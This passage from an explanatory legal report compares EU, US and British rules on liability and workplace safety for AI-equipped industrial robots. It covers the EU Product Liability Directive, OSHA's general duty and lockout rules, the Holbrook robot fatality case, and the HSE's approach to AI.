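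The Directive does not provide for disclosure after a near miss. If the technician had jumped clear, he would have had no damage to claim for, and his safety representative could not have used Article 9 to find out why the camera had failed to detect him.

### Proving that the product was defective

The Directive treats software as a product in its own right, which brings AI into its scope, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. The technician can sue the integrator for the whole cell, and can also sue the camera's maker if a defect in the camera made the cell defective. If both are liable, he can recover the full amount from either.

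Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The exemption does not protect an integrator that builds such software into a cell and sells the cell, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it integrated.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists two that are particularly relevant to AI:

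- The effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.
- For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

Because of the second item, each person that a person-detecting camera misses counts against it, although a single miss does not automatically make it defective. The maker could point out that no detector is perfect and that the documentation gave a miss rate of one in 10,000. The technician could answer that someone working beside the arm has never read that figure and expects the camera to work. The maker would have a better defence if the instructions clearly stated that the camera does not protect people who service the cell, and that they must cut the power before starting work.

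The technician normally has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier with several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
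- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The malfunction rule would not fit the Goseong robot well. According to the police, the robot picked up a box, which was its normal job, so the defect would lie in a design that let it do this while a person was holding the box. A claimant would do better to show that the design broke a mandatory safety rule, such as the Machinery Regulation's requirements on moving parts. A failure to stop is easier to present as a malfunction with the AI camera, because stopping for people is one of its functions.

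The technician also may not be able to use the presumption for missing disclosure if the decision log is gone, because a defendant cannot disclose a log that never existed or that it lawfully deleted. He could still argue that the log's absence made proof excessively difficult, but he would need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar misses at other plants.

The legal effect of a finding of "human error" depends on whose error it was. If the technician was partly at fault, the court may reduce or refuse compensation. But if a third party also contributed to the accident, for example a plant supervisor who switched the arm on while the technician was beside it, the court cannot reduce the integrator's liability to the technician for that reason.

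### Software that changes after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect is due to software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. "Control" includes being able to supply updates, even if the manufacturer doesn't supply them.

The results for the packing plant's camera would probably be as follows.

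| What happened before the accident | Who is liable as manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The integrator's update in June 2028 made the camera miss more people | The integrator |
| The integrator could have supplied an update needed for safety but did not | The integrator |
| The plant retrained the model by a procedure that the integrator had approved | The integrator, because it consented to the change |
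| The plant made a substantial modification without the integrator's consent | The plant |
| The plant retrained the model without consent, but this was not a substantial modification | Unclear |

When an integrator supplies the procedure for retraining a camera, the customer does not take on a manufacturer's duties, but the integrator remains liable for the retrained camera. The integrator therefore has good reason to insist on a demanding final test.

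In the fourth case, the plant becomes the manufacturer when it puts the modified cell into service. The Directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that nobody had placed on the market before, so the rule covers a modified cell only if the cell counts as a new product. The drafters evidently intended it to, because the ten-year limit on claims restarts after a substantial modification.

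In the last case, the technician might have no one to sue under the Directive. The plant is not a manufacturer, and the integrator would argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The technician could reply that the integrator kept control of the software because it could still send updates. The Directive's wording partly supports this argument, but it would be harsh to hold a company responsible for retraining it knew nothing about.

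Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in their control. The test is objective, so the defence does not succeed merely because a neural network's failures are hard to predict or because the maker did not find the defect. If tests with people carrying boxes would have revealed the misses, the defence should fail, even if the maker never ran such tests.

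Claims expire ten years after the sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years. For the packing plant's cell, the ten years end in March 2037, when the integrator may also discard the technical file. A worker injured by the cell in its twelfth year will have no claim under the Directive unless someone has substantially modified the cell in the meantime.

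### National laws in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the summer, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania have finished and another twelve states have drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

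The Bundestag has since passed Germany's bill, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release the governing coalition issued in the week of the vote. The vote was scheduled for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

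Delay matters because a directive binds states, and an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. If the packing plant's country passes its law only in late 2027 and does not make it retroactive, the parties could dispute whether the new rules cover a cell sold in March of that year.

The national laws will also differ, although the Directive leaves states little freedom to depart from it. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile information it already has into new documents. A Danish court could therefore require a readable timeline instead of raw log data. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a company presents existing evidence, and does not allow fines to enforce such an order. However, Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and its proposal may make it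 easier to claim that proof is excessively difficult. Reed Smith doubts whether states may vary that threshold, and expects that courts may have to decide.

### Workers' compensation and the employer's liability

Product liability is often not the first source of money after an accident. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for injuries at work without requiring proof of a defect or of anyone's fault. In return, many systems restrict lawsuits against the employer, which is the basis of Tesla's request to dismiss Hinterdobler's case. That restriction does not protect a separate robot maker, so his claim against FANUC could continue even if Tesla succeeded. He accuses FANUC of negligence, so he would have to prove that it was careless, which a claimant under the EU Directive would not have to do.

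Where national law allows a claim against the employer, the worker usually has to show that the employer failed in its duties, for example by sending someone to service an arm without making sure the power was off. The Directive does not affect these claims. A claim against the employer can also bring in evidence that a product claim may miss, such as the maintenance firm's training records and the instructions it gave that day.

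An employer that built the cell itself is also its manufacturer, because the Directive's definition covers a company that makes a product for its own use. An injured worker could then sue the employer over a defective product, and the employer could invoke national restrictions on suing employers. Article 15 forbids national law to exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and it makes no exception for employers. The worker therefore has a serious argument, but national courts may be reluctant to allow lawsuits that the compensation system was supposed to replace.

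Under Article 5, an insurer that has paid for the technician's treatment can bring his product claim if national law or a contract transfers it to the insurer. The insurer can then request the same disclosure from the integrator. If he had died, his heirs could also bring the claim and request disclosure. An insurer has more money for experts than an injured worker, and if it covers many plants, it may already know of other people the same camera failed to detect.

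## The United States and Great Britain

American and British law deals with AI in factories mainly by placing duties on employers. Neither country has a general AI law like the EU's. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell most factory machines without anyone's approval, although workplace rules require a recognised laboratory to approve some equipment, mainly electrical. Great Britain kept the EU's old product rules for machinery after it left the EU, but its safety regulator relies mostly on a workplace safety law from 1974.

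### The American general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives American employers two duties. They must follow the standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and, under the general duty clause, they must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. Congress meant the clause as a catch-all for hazards that no standard covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. This makes the clause important for new technology such as robots, since OSHA's *Robotics* confirms that no OSHA standard is specific to them.

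OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's handbook for inspectors, lists what OSHA must prove under the clause:

1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, and its own employees were exposed to it.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard, or it was too obvious to miss.
3. The hazard had killed or seriously injured someone, or was likely to do so.
4. There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

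Suppose a metalworking company in Ohio lets a humanoid robot carry parts past its workers, and the robot sometimes falls. Workers close enough to be hit are exposed to the hazard, and a fracture or concussion counts as serious harm. OSHA could use the company's near-miss reports or the manufacturer's warnings to show that the company recognised the hazard. It could show that a remedy is feasible by pointing to other companies that keep people out of their robots' work areas. But knowledge of the danger among warehouse companies alone would generally not prove that the metalworking industry recognised it.

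The second element gives employers a reason not to review a safety camera's logs. A near miss that the employer knows about is evidence that it recognised the hazard, so reviewing the logs and then doing nothing strengthens the case against it. An employer that deletes the logs unread can still be liable, because OSHA can also rely on what the industry knew. For a serious violation, it is enough that the employer could have discovered the hazard with reasonable diligence.

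The clause is also narrower than the EU's employer duties. OSHA normally cannot use it against a plant whose robot endangers only another company's technician, as happened in Goseong. But OSHA can cite several employers at one site for breaking a specific standard. It must issue a citation within six months of the exposure, unless the employer concealed the problem or misled the agency.

### Machine guarding and lockout

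Two existing standards cover most of the danger from a robot arm. The first, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to guard machines to protect operators and others nearby from hazards such as moving parts and flying chips. Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* quotes an estimate that 90% of machine guarding comes under this rule. The rule lists electronic safety devices among its examples of guarding methods, so it does not rule out a camera that detects people. But it sets no performance level or acceptable miss rate, so OSHA and the employer are left to argue about whether the camera protects people well enough.

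The second standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, known as the lockout rule, covers maintenance. Before servicing a machine, a worker must shut it down, isolate it from its energy sources, and put a personal lock on the isolating device so that nobody else can switch the power back on. The worker must also make safe any stored energy, such as pressure in a hydraulic line. Minor adjustments that are a routine part of production are exempt only if other measures protect the worker effectively.

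Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolating devices under the rule, because they act through the machine's control circuit. A trained model that keeps the arm still when it detects someone does not count either, for the same reason. Applying the rule to maintenance therefore does not require a difficult judgment about how reliable the model is.

OSHA's technical manual on robots describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned a sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor worked properly and signalled the robot to continue, and the arm hit the worker. A lock on the power supply would have helped, whereas a better sensor would not have.

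The lockout rule also requires the employer to write down its procedures, inspect their use at least once a year, and certify which machine and workers each inspection covered. The employer must also certify that workers have received training. None of these records shows which actions a robot's software selected before an accident.

### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

The American standard for industrial robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The Association for Advancing Automation, the robotics industry's trade association, announced it in September 2025 in *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 American National Standard for Industrial Robot Safety Now Available* (2025). Parts 1 and 2 adopt the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, according to ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025), while Part 3 is an American addition for companies that use robot cells. The Association for Advancing Automation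 (2026) announced in January that Part 3 was on sale. The full document is 403 pages long, according to The Robot Report.

R15.06 is not binding on its own. OSHA can make a private standard binding by incorporating it into a regulation, although only the standard's mandatory provisions then bind employers. OSHA has not incorporated R15.06, but the standard can still serve as evidence under the general duty clause in two ways.

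First, a standard can help prove that the industry recognised a hazard. The standard may be enough by itself if the employer's industry took part in the committee that wrote it. Otherwise, inspectors should normally use it only to support other evidence. Second, a standard can show that a remedy is feasible, since a committee of manufacturers and users is unlikely to have recommended something impossible.

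If a company calculates the separation distance from an outdated stopping time, a robot arm may reach a worker before it stops. The OSHA citation must describe the hazard as the arm hitting a worker, not the failure to use the formula in R15.06, because OSHA cannot use a private standard by itself to dictate a particular remedy. The company could recalculate the distance, slow the arm or put up a fence, as long as the result protects people.

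Part 3 may be the most useful to OSHA because it is written for users, and OSHA regulates employers. For learned safety functions, however, the new standard is much weaker evidence because the ISO text it adopts has no section on AI. An inspector who wanted to show that a camera's missed detections are a recognised hazard would have to rely mainly on the supplier's warnings, expert testimony and the employer's own records.

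### Federal and state guidance

OSHA's guidance is somewhat out of date. Its robotics page and technical manual still refer to the 2012 edition of R15.06. The manual says that AI allows robots to change their programming in response to sensor data, which can introduce additional hazards that "need to be recognized and addressed", but it doesn't explain how to address them.

Some of its general advice does apply to AI. It recommends a documented risk assessment at every stage from design to maintenance, tests before the first start-up, and regular checks of stopping performance. It also suggests monitoring the checksums of safety settings to detect changes. This would work well for a fixed model, because any change to its parameters would change the checksum. But if a model keeps learning, its checksum would change constantly, so the employer could not use it to tell an approved change from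 a dangerous one.

The manual is not a rule, but OSHA may use it to support citations under the two machine standards or the general duty clause, according to the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

States may run their own workplace safety programmes if these are at least as effective as OSHA's. Some set stricter rules, while others only offer advice. A leaflet from the Texas Department of Insurance (2025) recommends combining barriers and sensors with rules, training and protective equipment, and refers employers to OSHA's manual for details.

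The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is also voluntary. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A plant could use it to decide who is responsible for the floor camera, list the situations in which the camera might miss someone, measure how often it does, and decide when to take it out of service. The framework does not set an acceptable miss rate, and OSHA's list of standards and guidance for robots does not include it. A plant that records a high miss rate under the framework and keeps using the camera gives OSHA good evidence that it knew of the hazard.

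### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at Ventra Ionia Main, a car-parts plant in Michigan. The most detailed account is in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in her husband's lawsuit. The control system in this case used conventional programming, with no sign of machine learning.

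The line made trailer hitches in six zones, separated by walls that moved up and down. Robots in zone 130 put parts into fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot from zone 150 then reached over the lowered wall to take the finished hitch. To enter a zone, a technician had to press a button and wait for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped, and the walls rose to keep out robots from the neighbouring zones. The technician then put a lock on the open door so it could not close.

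The parties agreed on the most likely sequence of events. A hitch was out of position, and the robot from zone 150 stopped while stretched across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and took the robot's portable control panel. She then climbed over the lowered wall, which was only 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a raised platform, instead of going out and entering zone 140 through its own door. Because she had not used the door, zone 140 still had power and the wall to zone 130 stayed down.

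She moved the stuck robot out of the way. The sensors in zone 140 then apparently registered the fixture as empty, although it still held a hitch. The sensors were so sensitive that a shift of four millimetres could cause this error. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head against the one already there.

Within hours, engineers reprogrammed the line so that opening one door shut down all the zones involved. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door, so the new program would also have stopped zones 130 and 140. It would not necessarily have saved someone who climbed into the line without opening a door.

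Michigan's workplace safety agency, MIOSHA, issued one serious citation under the lockout rule. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, an anonymised summary, quotes the rule's requirement that employers develop, document and use procedures for controlling hazardous energy. The agency found that workers had not used lockout when entering the robot areas for minor adjustments. The citation did not cover the line's programming or the height of the wall.

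CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reports that the agency proposed a $7,000 fine and that the company had two weeks to appeal. The fine was probably the maximum for a serious violation at the time. According to ISHN's *Indiana OSHA cuts penalty 94% for fatality at Indiana auto parts facility*, Indiana's limit was still $7,000 because the state had not adopted the increases Congress ordered in 2015, while the federal limit had risen to $12,934.

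Penalties can be much higher if OSHA finds that an employer broke the rules wilfully. In June 2016, 20-year-old Regina Elsea and three co-workers entered a robot station at a car-parts plant in Cusseta to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA cited 23 violations, including 19 wilful ones that it counted separately, and the penalties exceeded $2 million, according to ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*. The penalties were more than 280 times as high as in the other case, although the two deaths were similar.

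### The lawsuit over Holbrook's death

In March 2017, her husband, William Holbrook, sued five companies connected with the equipment, but not her employer. The Register's *Family of technician slain by factory robot sues everyone involved* (2017) quotes the complaint's argument that feasible alternative designs could have prevented the harm without making the line much less useful. The quick reprogramming appears to support this. A federal rule of evidence limits the use of later repairs to prove a defect, but if the defendant disputes that a safer design was feasible, a court may admit them to show that it was.

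One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. In September 2021, Judge Hala Jarbou ruled on the claims against Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line, and Prodomax, the integrator that designed it.

William Holbrook argued that the line's control program was not a product and that he could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim. Judge Jarbou disagreed because the robots could not have moved as a line without the program. The case therefore came under Michigan's product liability law, which caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent. Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under that law, so she dismissed it from the case. Treating software as a product helped the defendants here, although it helps injured people under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

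*Software Liability* (2022), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that most American courts have found that software is not a product, so a ruling that treated it as one may be an outlier.

Prodomax also argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Under Michigan law, this defence fails if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Jarbou found that Prodomax had foreseen it, because its engineering manager testified that the walls were there to stop people from moving between zones that way. She allowed the product liability claims against Prodomax to continue, but did not decide whether the line was defective.

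Under this reasoning, installing a safeguard can prove that an integrator foresaw the danger. But leaving it out would be worse, since a court can also ask what the integrator should have foreseen. A sensible integrator would assume that someone may try to get around every safeguard, and check what happens if they succeed.

### If the line's control had been learned

If a trained model had decided which zones to stop when someone entered, most of the employer's duties under American law would have stayed the same. Workers would still have needed lockout, and the employer effective guards. The lockout rule also requires new training when a change to a machine creates a new hazard, so an employer whose robots kept learning would have had to watch for such changes.

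The integrator would have had no extra duty to test the model or have it approved before sale. The judge's reasoning about the control program would probably have applied to the trained model too, because the line could not have worked without it. But engineers could not have corrected the model in a few hours by rewriting one rule. The safer remedy would have been a separate, conventional circuit that stopped every zone when any door opened.

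EU law would make a larger difference to the integrator of a similar line sold after 20 January 2027. If the model counted as "self-evolving", a notified body would have to assess it, and the line would have to record the model's safety-related decisions. The technical file might also have to describe the model's data and testing.

Even that record might not explain the accident. The fixture sensors served production, so a log limited to safety-related decisions might omit the false "empty" reading. An integrator should also record any production signal that can bring a robot into an area where people work.

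A learned model could instead have replaced the fixture sensors. A good one might have detected the hitch that the sensors missed, which would probably have kept the robot out. But if the fixture had been empty, the model would have let the robot in even with a person there, because it would have been designed to detect only hitches.

### Great Britain: "so far as is reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers have a similar duty to other people whom their work may endanger, such as technicians visiting a plant.

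The Court of Appeal explained the phrase "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

For example, suppose the yearly risk of a death at a robot cell is one in 5,000, and a scanner would halve it. Over ten years, fitting scanners to 1,000 such cells would prevent about one death. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit per cell is about £2,000. A scanner that costs £3,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer should probably buy it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the scanner cost £200,000, the employer would have a much stronger argument against buying it. For a learned safety function,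 the risk reduction is the hard part to estimate, since few employers know how much risk remains with a camera in place.

The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 also require employers to provide suitable equipment, maintain it, and inspect it where its safety depends on the installation. Employers must prevent access to dangerous moving parts or stop the parts before anyone reaches them. Control systems must be safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and employers must allow for the failures expected in use when choosing them. A camera that occasionally misses people has such a failure, so the rest of the cell must allow for it.

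The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which are based on the EU's old Machinery Directive, cover the sale of machines and have no category for machine learning. Devices that detect people are on the regulations' list of higher-risk products, but their makers can avoid outside assessment by following suitable standards. Section 6 of the 1974 Act also requires designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to make equipment safe for use at work. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, a minister confirmed that this duty covers AI and machine-learning software. Suppliers must do whatever testing is necessary, but the Act does not specify the tests.

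### The Health and Safety Executive's approach to AI

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published an outline of its approach to AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE considers that existing law covers AI because the law sets goals and does not depend on the technology. If AI affects safety at work, the employer must assess the risk, including cybersecurity threats, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also monitors the market for workplace machinery, so it can deal with both the employer and the supplier.

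This approach avoids some of the EU's problems with definitions. An employer does not have to decide whether a model is "self-evolving" or high-risk before assessing it, and the same duty covers a robot, a safety camera and a chatbot that gives maintenance advice. But it gives employers little help in deciding how much testing is enough. HSE hopes companies will eventually manage AI like any other risk as benchmarks develop, but an employer who buys a safety camera now has to assess it without those benchmarks.

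HSE has studied about 250 cases of AI in the industries it regulates. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists four main areas: maintenance, safety management, control of equipment and process plant, and worker monitoring. HSE has also reviewed machinery safety standards for ways to support the safe use of robots and AI, and examined AI in process plants where an accident could be catastrophic.

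HSE plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI. It is also investigating "cognitive offloading" (leaving mental work to a machine) in major-hazard industries. The investigation could supply some of the evidence on oversight that short laboratory experiments cannot.

HSE also plans to consult on changes to the rules for reporting accidents and dangerous occurrences, including a digital reporting service. The digital form would be a good place to add a question about trained models, since accident records usually don't include one.

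Using AI to monitor workers is more controversial. At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill of the trade union Unite said he had seen it used excessively. Sarah Albon, HSE's chief executive, replied that monitoring was not "Big Brother" unless its use went beyond safety, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*.

### Northern Ireland

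Northern Ireland follows EU product rules for machinery under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there, so the EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Northern Ireland. The EU has told the UK that the Act should apply there, but the UK had not decided whether to agree by August 2026, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

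The department's assessment, dated 3 August, includes a UK government memorandum on the 2026 amendment. Only the part of the amendment that changes the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. But that part is due to bring many of the AI Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and manufacturers who sell in Northern Ireland will have to meet them even if the UK never accepts the AI Act.

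The AI Act's duties for software that manages workers will not apply to employers in Northern Ireland. From December 2027, a factory in Dublin that uses high-risk AI to assign jobs must keep the system's logs and appoint competent people to oversee it. A factory in Belfast using the same software will have only its ordinary duties under local safety, employment and data protection law.

The memorandum also interprets the high-risk test broadly, as the Commission's draft guidelines do. Even so, the UK government expects the immediate effect to be small, because few machines currently meet the test. Companies at two meetings in Belfast were more concerned about complying with the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation at the same time.

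In Great Britain, new regulations in 2026 continue to recognise CE-marked machines that meet EU requirements. The government plans to align British machinery rules with the EU Machinery Regulation and is considering AI requirements as part of that work. Until it aligns the rules, a company that sells a learning safety system only in Great Britain can follow the 2008 rules and avoid the EU's compulsory assessment by a notified body.

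### Four points of comparison

The table compares the rules for a robot cell that contains AI. The EU column describes the position from 20 January 2027.

| | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before sale | None for most factory machines | The manufacturer's own assessment; outside assessment for some listed machines if standards do not cover them | The same approach, but a notified body is compulsory for "self-evolving" safety functions |
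| Records | Injury records; lockout procedures, inspections and training | Technical file; risk assessment, in writing if there are five or more employees; inspection results | Technical file, software log and employer's risk assessment; for some learning systems, a record of safety-related decisions |
| Human oversight | No AI rule, but workers control the power during maintenance | No AI rule, but machines need suitable stop controls | Learning machines must remain correctable; fuller requirements are due by August 2028 |
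| Consulting workers | No general federal right, although unions can bargain over safety | A right to consultation in good time about new technology | A similar right under the Framework Directive |

The differences before sale may shrink in practice. The UK government expects most machinery companies to meet the EU's AI requirements because they sell mainly to the EU. An American employer could also benefit if it buys a machine designed for both markets, but its contract would have to require the documents. OSHA's manual already recommends writing compliance with R15.06 into the contract with the integrator and checking compliance when the robot cell arrives. The employer could add the camera's test results and a description of its training data to those contract terms.

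Worker consultation is harder to secure through a contract. The manual only advises that integrators should "ideally" involve workers in the risk assessment. In the Holbrook case, Prodomax argued that it had received no reports of anyone climbing over the walls. Maintenance workers usually know which shortcuts people take when a line stops, and an integrator who asks them before finishing the design has a chance to make those shortcuts safe or unnecessary.
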